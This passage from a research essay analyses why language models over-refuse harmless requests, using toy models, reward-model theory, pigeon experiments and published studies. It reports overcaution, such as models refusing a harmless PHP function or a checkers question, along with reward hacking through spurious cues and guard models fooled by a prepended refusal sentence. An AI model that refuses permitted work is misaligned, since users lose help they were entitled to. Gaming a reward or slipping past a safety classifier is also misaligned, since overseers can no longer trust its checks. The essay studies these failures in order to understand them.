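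Researchers have worked extensively on how to assign credit over time. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) classifies 56 methods by how finely they divide the credit and how they compute it. According to Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, most reinforcement learning algorithms give an action more credit the closer it came to the outcome. If a long series of correct actions ends in a single mistake, the correct actions share the blame. Credit assignment in language model training is often even less precise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, both give every token in a response the same signal.

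Dividing the credit more finely cannot settle which cue in the request mattered. The policy gradient assigns credit only to what the model generated and treats the request as a given condition, so no part of the penalty can fall on the word "kill" in a user's request. In the example of the script that copies a flatmate's messages, a perfect value model might place the whole penalty on the line of code that opens the messages, but it would still be unclear which feature of the request made that line wrong.

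Sampling more answers doesn't help either. If a model writes eight answers to one request, an irrelevant turn of phrase will probably appear in good and bad answers alike, and its effect will average out. But all eight answers respond to the same request, and only comparing different requests can show which of a request's features mattered. Oks's argument is therefore stronger for features of requests than for the features of outputs that the essay discusses.

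In long tasks, errors in assigning credit over time can still cause errors in assigning credit over cues. Suppose an agent reads a calendar and, forty steps later, deletes someone else's files. If every step receives the penalty, the model also becomes less likely to read calendars in similar contexts, and any feature of those contexts could become a cue. In an exchange of one request and one answer, however, over-refusal is mainly a problem of assigning credit over cues, because the cue is in the request.

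Schubert studied a simple version of the cue problem by adding irrelevant factors to small game-like tasks. An algorithm given a map of which factors affected which could ignore the irrelevant ones, and it learned more efficiently than without the map. Nobody has such a map for the requests people send to chatbots.

### A toy model with two weights

A small calculation shows how a harmless word can gain control of refusals. Suppose that a model refuses with probability

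$$P = \sigma(-3 + w_h h + w_k k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry formula, $h$ is 1 if the request has harmful intent and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is 1 if it contains the word "kill". The weights $w_h$ and $w_k$ start at zero, so the model begins by refusing about 5% of all requests. Assume that the $-3$ stays fixed.

Let $\Delta$ be the score for refusing minus the score for answering. The expected score then changes with each weight as follows:

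$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_h} = P(1-P)\,\Delta\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k} = P(1-P)\,\Delta\,k$$

If every penalised request has harmful intent and also contains "kill", then $h$ and $k$ are both 1 and the two expressions are identical. The weights grow at the same rate, and nothing in training can separate them. When both reach 3, the model behaves like this:

| Request | Sum inside $\sigma$ | Refusal rate |
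|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with "kill" | 3 | 95% |
| Harmless, with "kill" | 0 | 50% |
| Harmful, without "kill" | 0 | 50% |
| Harmless, without "kill" | −3 | 5% |

The model does well on the harmful requests it trained on, but it refuses half of the harmless requests that contain the word and answers half of the harmful requests that lack it. The misplaced weight on the word therefore makes the model less safe as well as less helpful.

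If we now add an equal number of harmless requests containing "kill" and score refusals of them one point below helpful answers, each of these requests pushes $w_k$ down by 0.25 (in units of the learning rate). Each harmful request pushes both weights up by about 0.05, so the weight on "kill" falls more than four times as fast as the weight on harmful intent rises. The refusal rate for harmful requests first dips to about 90%, because "kill" had supplied half of the evidence for refusing them. By the time $w_k$ reaches zero, $w_h$ is a little above 6, and the model refuses about 5% of harmless "kill" requests and 97% of harmful ones. Adding harmful requests without the word would instead raise $w_h$ but leave $w_k$ at 3.

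The error occurs because training never included a harmless request containing "kill". Rarity plays no part, since the two weights grow together whether there are three penalised requests or three million, and further training on the same kind of request makes the error worse. With both weights at 4, the model would refuse 73% of harmless requests containing "kill".

Missing contrast has had this effect in a real model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose training data the research institute Ai2 has published. About 250 of the training examples correct a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these corrections,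 or with added questions whose premises were true, the models rejected fewer true premises but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Tülu 3 learned this habit by imitating written answers, so the result doesn't show that penalties have the same effect.

The closest reinforcement learning experiment concerns web searches. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. In one run, they put the tag WEB_INDEX_742 in front of every factual question. After training, adding the tag to school maths problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, so a reward based on final answers would have done little to correct the habit.

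Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accompanied factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, the cue raised searches on harder maths problems by about 12 percentage points. At 70% it had no effect. If refusals worked the same way, a moderate share of harmless "kill" requests might be enough to prevent the error. But the researchers trained only one model for each setting and rewarded correct answers rather than penalising harmful ones.

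Subtracting half a point for every search that a second model judged unnecessary eliminated the effect. This feedback adds a judgement about whether a search was needed, so it does more than divide the final score among the steps.

### What scarcity adds

Scarcity matters for features that have no real connection with harm. Suppose that requests vary in 1,000 independent harmless features, such as a greeting or a mention of Python, and that each occurs in 30% of requests, harmful or not. The expected number of features present in all of $n$ penalised requests is

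$$1000 \times 0.3^n$$

With three penalised requests, about 27 features are expected to appear in all of them by chance, and nothing in those requests alone distinguishes these features from harmful intent. With ten penalised requests, the expected number falls to about 0.006.

With so many coincidences, each cue would receive little weight. If harmful intent and 27 chance cues share a total weight of 6 equally, each gets about 0.2. The model would refuse a harmless request with one of the cues 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% for a request with none. A typical harmless request would contain about eight cues, and the model would refuse it about 22% of the time. Very scarce penalties might therefore make a model more cautious overall without producing one obvious trigger. The model would also be bad at refusing harmful requests, because harmful intent would carry no more weight than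 a chance cue such as a greeting.

A feature can gain some weight without appearing in every penalised request. With ten penalised requests, about 11 of the 1,000 features would appear in at least seven. With thirty, the expected number of features appearing in at least 21 is about 0.007. On these assumptions, a few dozen independent examples would remove nearly all of the strong coincidences.

A chance link between a harmless cue and refusal can also last only if the training data lacks ordinary requests with the same cue. If the cue is a greeting, for example, ordinary requests that open with one should weaken the link, as extinction weakened the pigeons' rituals. A feature that is rare in ordinary requests would be corrected less, but it is also less likely to appear in several penalised requests by chance.

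Developers typically train on far more than thirty harmful requests, which counts against chance cues as a general explanation. But the requests may not be independent. If a thousand of them come from one template that opens with "good morning", they provide only one independent sample of the greeting. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tülu 3's data. The word "elucidate" occurs there about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes responds to formal vocabulary with code that nobody requested. The association arose by accident from how the developers assembled the data, but more examples from the same source would not remove it.

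If a developer replaced all the penalised requests with new ones from unrelated sources, the greeting would probably lose its link with refusal. A correlated cue such as "kill" would still be linked with refusal, because its connection with harm is real. The analogy with superstition therefore fits only cues that were linked with refusal by chance.

A cue's meaning also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues marked the factual questions with headers typical of Python code, the headers raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. Tags that suggested looking something up raised them by up to 39 points, though they accompanied the factual questions no more consistently. If refusals work similarly, "good morning" would make a poor trigger even if it coincided perfectly with penalties, whereas "kill" would make a good one because the model already associates it with harm.

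### How a reward model passes on a cue

The toy model assumed correct scores, but in RLHF the reward model can pick up a cue before the policy does. Suppose that the reward model scores a refusal above an answer by

$$\Delta r = -3 + v_h h + v_k k$$

and that the only requests for which labellers preferred refusals were harmful ones containing "kill". The weights $v_h$ and $v_k$ then grow together, as $w_h$ and $w_k$ did. When both reach 4, the reward model scores a refusal one point above a helpful answer to a harmless request containing "kill", even if no labeller ever preferred such a refusal. The labellers made no mistake in this case. The reward model generalised badly from their choices.

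The policy then trains on fresh prompts, and harmless requests containing "kill" no longer correct the error. They make it worse, because the reward model favours refusing them. Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. If the policy can only refuse or answer, the odds of refusal that maximise the RLHF objective are

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the refusal rate before this stage and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $P_0$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one point raises the refusal rate to 99.9%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the same lead means only a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer the refusal.

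Experiments confirm that reward models can learn accidental patterns from little data. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), which includes tests on machine translation, shows that a small number of examples with a spurious pattern can make a learned reward model score text containing that pattern more highly. In one training run, the policy began to use the phrase "in accordance with" unusually often.

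OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial case in which the company's models started mentioning goblins. It reports that a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy system prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Oks attributes the goblins to coarse and sparse feedback, but OpenAI's account suggests that the reward consistently favoured the wrong thing, in which case more of the same feedback would have produced more goblins.

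The case shows that a reward can teach a model an unintended habit, which can spread beyond the condition in which the model learned it. It supports the present view only indirectly, because the goblins were a rewarded feature of the answers, whereas a refusal cue is a feature of the request that became associated with a penalty.

### Predictions and the weakest point

If a harmless cue controls refusal, replacing it should change the refusal rate even when the meaning stays the same, for example when a user asks how to "end" a Python process instead of how to "kill" it. The model should comply more often with harmful requests that lack the cue. Extra training on harmless requests should help much more if they contain the cue.

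Chance cues should differ between models, as the pigeons' rituals should have differed between birds, and should fade as independent examples accumulate. Correlated cues should be similar across models and should persist even after more penalties of the same kind.

The weakest point of the view is its assumption that the model learns about the harmless cue as easily as about harmful intent. Pretraining may already have given the model a clear representation of harmful intent. If so, a penalty would mostly strengthen the link between intent and refusal, and would do little to link the harmless cue to refusal.

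The toy model can include this difference. Suppose that harmful intent registers in the network twice as strongly as the word "kill", so that $h$ is 2 instead of 1 when intent is present. Its weight then grows twice as fast, and each unit of weight counts double, so intent contributes four times as much as the word. Intent contributes 4.8 of the total of 6, and "kill" contributes 1.2. The model still refuses 95% of the harmful requests it trained on, but it refuses only 14% of the harmless ones containing "kill", down from 50%. If the word registers twice as strongly as the intent, the model refuses 86% of those harmless requests.

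Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether ease of detection affects which cues a model relies on. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, the model earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above six out of ten, and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared before the high ratings but was irrelevant to the task. Across several such tasks, when the relevant and irrelevant cues always occurred together, the model tended to rely on whichever it could detect more easily.

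Counterexamples, in which the companion appeared without the real signal, reduced this reliance. The proportion of counterexamples needed in the training data depended on how hard the real signal was to detect. It was 1% in one task, 5% in the task with ratings and 50% in a task where the signal was the amount of whitespace. In the whitespace task, a high proportion of counterexamples apparently taught the model to write negative text regardless of the prompt. By analogy, a model that is bad at recognising harmful intent might learn from many harmless "kill" requests never to refuse a request containing that word.

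Any language model can detect a single word more easily than harmful intent, which often depends on the whole request. Larger models should be better at recognising intent, so this view would explain the refusals of 2023 better than today's. Röttger and colleagues note that Llama 2 refused more safe prompts than a Mistral model a tenth of its size. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Mistral had deliberately released its model without moderation.

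The search experiment is better evidence that a cue can keep some control over a model's behaviour even when a clear signal competes with it. The 7-billion-parameter model trained by Yang and colleagues could surely distinguish maths problems from factual questions, yet the tag still led it to search the web on about 40% of school maths problems. This may be because nothing in training required the model to rely on the type of question rather than the tag.

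More capable models have also refused requests that merely sounded risky. Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for prompts on which a model misbehaves. Using it, they found that the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a harmless PHP function named purchaseVoucher because it treated the financial vocabulary as a sign of fraud. For Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, all 75 prompts the search produced were harmless requests that the model refused. For Opus 4.5, the largest of the three, only 1% were. Since the tool looks for failures, these figures are not refusal rates in normal use. Opus 4.5 may recognise intent better, but differences in how Anthropic trained the three models could also explain the contrast.

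## The view that the feedback itself rewards excessive caution

A model that refuses to write a function named purchaseVoucher may have learned what its feedback rewarded. If the developers penalised harmful answers heavily and needless refusals lightly, refusing had the higher expected reward whenever fraud was even slightly likely. On this view, the fault lies with the labellers, the written policy or the reward model, whether or not penalties were rare or late.

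### When refusing is the better bet

Suppose that a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Refusing a harmless request costs $C_{\text{false}}$, answering a harmful one costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of refusing is then $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and the expected cost of answering is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

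If answering a harmful request is penalized 19 times as heavily as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of harm. If 1,000 requests each have a 6% chance of being harmful, refusing them all produces about 940 wrong refusals, for a total penalty of 940 units. Answering them all lets through about 60 harmful requests at 19 units each, for a total of 1,140. Refusing is the right policy under these penalties, even though 94% of the refusals are mistakes.

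Policy gradient training pushes a model towards this threshold without computing it. If the network cannot distinguish those 1,000 requests, training makes it more likely to refuse each of them, because refusals score better on average than answers.

Whether such caution is excessive depends on who decides how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. A ratio of 19 is far too low for a request about nerve agents and far too high for one about rude limericks, so a developer who applies a single ratio to everything will get one of them wrong. The two errors also affect developers and users differently. A harmful answer can end up in the news, whereas a user who meets a needless refusal will probably just rephrase the question or give up.

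### Killeen's pigeons

Peter Killeen made the same argument about animals in his 1978 paper *Superstition: a matter of bias, not detectability*. Skinner's account of the rituals implies that pigeons are bad at telling what they caused from what happened by itself. Killeen tested this in an experiment that Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe describe and repeat in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* A pigeon pecked at a lit key, which went dark sometimes because of a peck and sometimes by itself. Two side keys then lit up. The pigeon pecked the right-hand key to report that it had turned the light off or the left-hand key to report that it hadn't, and correct reports earned food.

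Killeen's birds were correct on 80–90% of trials, so they could mostly tell the difference. But when one kind of correct report earned more food than the other, they gave that report more often. If a correct "I did it" earns $m_1$ and a correct "I didn't do it" earns $m_0$, a bird does best to claim responsibility when the probability that it caused the change is above

$$\frac{m_0}{m_0 + m_1}$$

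The bird's choice follows the same rule as the refusal threshold, with rewards in place of costs. If a correct "I did it" brings three times the reward of a correct "I didn't", the bird should report "I did it" whenever the probability that it did is above 25%. It will often claim credit for things it did not do, without being confused about cause and effect. People may hold false beliefs for similar reasons. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* suggests that false beliefs can do less harm than missing a real connection, such as the one between rustling leaves overhead and a predator.

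Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested whether six pigeons could tell which events they had caused. The birds were fairly accurate when the event was the key turning off, less accurate when it was a three-second blackout, and close to chance when it was a delivery of food, even after extra training. Since Skinner's birds received food, confusion about causes could explain more of their behaviour than Killeen allowed. Gomes-Ng and colleagues argue against this conclusion, because birds that wrongly credited themselves with the food should have reported "I did it" too often. Instead, the birds favoured the right-hand key whichever report it stood for, perhaps because it was easier to reach from the perch. The researchers did not vary the size of the rewards, so their results don't bear on Killeen's finding about payoffs.

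Applied to over-refusal, Killeen's claim would be that a model may be able to tell a request to kill a Python process from a request to kill a person and still refuse the first, because training rewarded refusal.

### What labellers and policies rewarded

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's early assistants became too cautious. The company collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The second set therefore taught the reward model what to avoid but little about how to handle a harmful request well, and a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Many of the resulting models gave the same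 exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The reward scores fit this explanation. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. A reward for harmlessness alone would therefore tend to favour the less helpful of two answers.

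Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, blamed the labels more directly, saying that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The older assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new method replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model guided by about ten written principles. When the researchers compared the finished models, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They say this instruction is why the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels did not score further ahead of a purely helpful one on harmlessness. How well evasive replies scored therefore depended partly on the instructions given to crowdworkers.

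This explanation is incomplete. The crowdworkers rewarded evasion of harmful requests, which does not by itself explain why the model is also cautious with harmless messages, such as a user's complaint about a bad day.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic warns that training a model on a narrow, rigid rule could make it self-protective. Its example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this is not in the person's interest. Such a model may come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the needs of the person it is talking to, and its caution could then appear in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not as an experimental result.

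Developers' policies have sometimes explicitly required over-refusal. OpenAI used to instruct its models to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that too closely resembled one. A model that refused a harmless request because of such a resemblance was following this policy. Lambert notes that the balance between safety and other abilities depends on the developers' guidelines for selecting data as well as on the training method.

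Developers can also adjust the balance by changing the amount of safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tracked the rates of safety policy violations and false refusals together as it changed the mix of training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. To limit false refusals, Meta added borderline requests that teach the model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

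Adding safety data can make a model refuse more safe prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 256 safety examples with stock refusals complied with 48% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while a version trained on 1,024 complied with only 24%. The extra examples added almost no safety, because the model trained on 256 already complied with 3% or less of the harmful prompts. When the training answers gave the reasons for refusing but left out the refusal, compliance with safe prompts stayed above 70% at every dataset size, and compliance with harmful prompts never exceeded 6%. These models learned by imitation, so no labeller scored their answers. The comparison suggests that the quantity of safety data matters less than how much of it consists of stock refusals.

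### Rules in place of rankings

If human rankings make models too cautious, replacing them should help. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tested this at OpenAI. They broke the company's policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities was added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

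$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ the probability that statement $i$ is true of the response, and $w_i$ its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total would rank responses in the order the policy required. For a harmful request, a brief and polite refusal had to rank above a judgmental one, and both had to rank above a harmful answer. For a safe request, a helpful answer had to rank above a refusal. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the grading model.

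For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a second model on human safety rankings and a third on helpfulness data alone. Team members then judged all three models' responses without knowing which model had written them. The test had 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Training | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
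| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human rankings refused about 15% of safe requests, five times as many as the model trained with rules. It was also somewhat safer, so part of the difference is a choice about how much risk to accept. The gap was narrower on 198 safe prompts from XSTest, where the models refused 4.5% and 0.5% respectively. In a smaller model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human rankings cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points, which is good evidence that the reward had been causing the refusals.

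The first model trained on the human rankings refused *every* safe request in the test set and scored perfectly on safety. The labellers had not been asked to favour refusals. Their instructions described a good response to each kind of request, but did not say how many safe requests should come with a refusal for them to rank low. Only a third did. The data therefore contained three times as many well-ranked refusals as badly ranked ones, and the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. This is equivalent to setting $C_{\text{false}}$ close to zero in the threshold formula, which lowers the threshold to near zero as well and makes refusing everything the best policy.

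Mu and colleagues corrected this by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe request with a refusal. The model in the table was trained with that correction.

The failed run supports the view that rewards cause over-refusal, but it also makes this view harder to distinguish from the previous one. The labellers' individual judgements were apparently sound, and the reward model went wrong because the data lacked contrast. The penalty for *refusing* was arguably too sparse. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet that was enough to make the policy refuse every safe request in the test.

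Rules have biases too, because somebody has to write them and the grading model has to apply them correctly. Mu and colleagues' largest grading model judged the statements with about 94% accuracy and their smallest with about 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. Human labellers can also misjudge replies when their instructions are vague. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

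### When refusal wording passes for safety

Many developers check responses with guard models, classifiers that label a request or response as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) found that some guards treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore do well in training by detecting an apology, without checking what comes after it.

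To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses. A guard trained on WildGuardMix had correctly flagged 67% of 282 harmful responses. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, more than half of those it had flagged. Neutral sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", had this effect on fewer than 1%. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. "I cannot" by itself reversed about 5% of the verdicts, and the full sentence reversed 21%. Two guards whose training data included more varied safe responses, such as explanations and offers of other help, changed their verdicts on only 5–6%, about as often as they did for neutral sentences.

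Feng and colleagues studied guards as filters and did not train a language model against one, so the effects of using a guard to supply the reward can only be inferred. A harmful answer that opened with an apology could escape its penalty. The effect on harmless requests would depend on how often the guard flags good answers by mistake. Suppose it flags 10% of helpful answers to chemistry questions, and an opening refusal cuts the rate to 2%. The policy would then earn a better safety score for declining first, even if it went on to answer in full. Llama 2's reply about killing time at an airport has this form, although nobody has shown that a guard caused it.

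In this scenario, the claim that nothing was misattributed would hold only for the language model, which would have learned correctly from its reward. The guard would already have made a misattribution when learning from its labels.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4 and introduced safe completions for GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply, whereas safe-completion training scores the response itself. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods.

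During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the safety $s$ of a response between 0 and 1, and another scores its helpfulness $h$ on the same scale. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously unsafe answer receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward because it is unhelpful. Indirect help also counts, so a refusal that includes an explanation and a useful alternative scores higher.

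Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores changes the threshold for refusing. Suppose a full answer would have a helpfulness of 1 but a probability $q$ of receiving a safety score of 0, and a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1. The full answer scores $1-q$ on average and the refusal scores 0.1, so refusing is better only if $q$ is above 90%. The 5% threshold was based on the assumption that a miss could be penalized 19 times as heavily as a wrong refusal, whereas here the worst possible response scores only 0.1 less than a bare refusal. The model has less incentive to gamble on dangerous answers if it can give a general answer that leaves out the operational details. Such an answer might score 0.6 with hardly any risk, which beats the full answer whenever $q$ is above 40%.

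OpenAI tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automated grader rated helpfulness from 1, for a worthless reply such as a bare refusal, to 4. Safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe responses by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. Human reviewers also compared the models' responses to another 2,000 prompts. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other's.

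These results show that changing the reward changes how a model declines. They are weaker evidence about over-refusal, because OpenAI did not report how often either model refused benign prompts. The largest gain came on malicious requests, where the new model gave more useful refusals instead of bare ones. The gain on benign requests may have been small because the old model rarely refused them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

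### One request in two wordings

OpenAI's paper also contains the best evidence against the view that caution alone explains over-refusal. o3, an older OpenAI model that had refusal training, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. The first began "Determine the minimum electric-match current", and the second began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

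OpenAI regards the second wording as slightly more malicious, and neither request is clearly harmless. But the information and its possible uses are the same, so wrongly answering or wrongly refusing should do the same harm in both cases. A model with a single threshold for refusal would treat the two requests differently only if its estimate of harm changed with the wording. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, o3 described the first request as "technical calculations/design" and the second as being about instructions for making an explosive or incendiary device.

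A defender of the caution view can reply that small differences in wording matter when the threshold for refusal is low. If one wording suggests a 4% chance of harm and another 6%, a model with a 5% threshold will answer the first and refuse the second, while a model with a 50% threshold will answer both. Changes in wording would then have visible effects only because the feedback had made the model so cautious. This seems right, and it means both explanations can apply at once, with penalties setting the threshold and cues adding to the estimated chance of harm.

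However, the penalties for mistakes cannot explain which cues trigger refusals. Winning at checkers is not plausibly more dangerous than building a weapon in Minecraft, yet Llama 2 refused only the checkers question. If a lower threshold for refusal had been the cause, the model should have refused the Minecraft question as well.

The two views also imply different responses to harmful requests. A model that is merely more cautious should refuse more requests of every kind, as Mu and colleagues' model did when it refused about 15% of safe requests and produced nothing unsafe. A model that relies on a harmless cue should answer harmful requests that lack the cue. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind Killeen's argument, can distinguish these patterns by measuring a model's caution separately from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

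## The view that refusal spreads by similarity, however it is trained

Both explanations so far depend on how feedback scores a model's answers, but a model can also learn to over-refuse by copying written refusals, without any scores. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper about editing a model's weights so that it refuses one category of harmful request, demonstrates this with a baseline. The researchers fine-tuned several models on about 700 harmful prompts per category, each paired with a stock refusal, and no harmless prompts. In every combination of model and category but one, the fine-tuned model refused at least 30% of harmless prompts. The exception, a small Gemma model trained to refuse hateful requests, refused 18.6% of harmless prompts and 99.6% of harmful ones.

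On the third view, refusal spreads to harmless requests through ordinary generalisation. A network that learns to give a response to one request becomes more likely to give it to similar requests, and some harmless requests are similar to harmful ones. Both penalties and imitation can start this process.

### How training on one request changes the answer to another

Let $z(x)$ be the log-odds that the model refuses request $x$, so that its refusal probability is $P(x) = \sigma(z(x))$. Suppose that training pairs a harmful request $x$ with a refusal. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the model's parameters by

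$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(1 - P(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z(x)$$

The bracket is the gap between the target, certain refusal, and what the model does now. The gradient $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the refusal of $x$. But the model uses the same parameters for every request, so the step also changes the log-odds of refusing some other request $x'$. For a small step,

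$$\Delta z(x') \approx \nabla_\theta z(x') \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(1 - P(x)\big)\,K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta z(x)$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly the network treats two requests. It is large and positive if the same parameters make the network more likely to refuse both requests, and zero if its responses to them depend on different parameters.

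A small example shows the effect. Suppose that only three parameters matter, which respond to harmful intent, to the word "kill" and to the form of a how-to question. Asking how to kill a neighbour involves all three, so its gradient is (1, 1, 1). Asking how to kill a Python process gives (0, 1, 1), and asking how to boil an egg gives (0, 0, 1). All three requests start with log-odds of −3. If we train on the first request alone until its log-odds have risen by 6, the other two rise in proportion to their kernels, by 4 and 2:

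| Request | Kernel with the harmful request | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a neighbour | 3 | 5% | 95% |
| Kill a Python process | 2 | 5% | 73% |
| Boil an egg | 1 | 5% | 27% |

The word "kill" contributes to the kernel here, so the same refusal can be described as a response to a cue or as an effect of similarity. In a real model, if a single cue is responsible, replacing one word should remove most of the refusals. But a kernel may add up thousands of small resemblances, none of which matters much alone, so replacing one word might remove few refusals.

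In a real language model, $z$ is a list of scores, one for each possible next token, and the kernel is a matrix. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the change in the log-probabilities as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x', x)\,\mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Ren's simplest demonstration uses handwritten digits. After one large step on an image of a 4, the network gives a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, which looks similar, and barely changes its prediction for a 0.

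The training method enters the formula through $\mathcal{G}$. Imitation pushes towards a written answer, and a policy gradient multiplies the push by the advantage, but in both cases the kernel determines how far the effect spreads to other requests. Ren applies the same analysis to supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and GRPO. Ren and Sutherland used it earlier, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned as the answer to another. A refusal given to the wrong question could be the same fault.

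The training method does matter in one respect. Imitation specifies what the model should say, whereas a penalty only makes one answer less likely, without specifying its replacement. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" in preference optimisation, in which making an improbable answer even less likely moves probability towards the answer that was already most likely. If that answer is a stock refusal, penalties might strengthen it more than similarity alone would. This is a conjecture, since their experiments did not concern refusals.

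The formula describes a single small step, and it stays useful over a whole training run only if the kernel changes little. This is often roughly true of fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that the kernel often described training well when the task was posed as a prompt. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to its starting point above 0.99 in some cases. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can depart from the linear approximation. A long run of reinforcement learning could move a model further than the fine-tuning in these studies.

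### What the kernel measurements found

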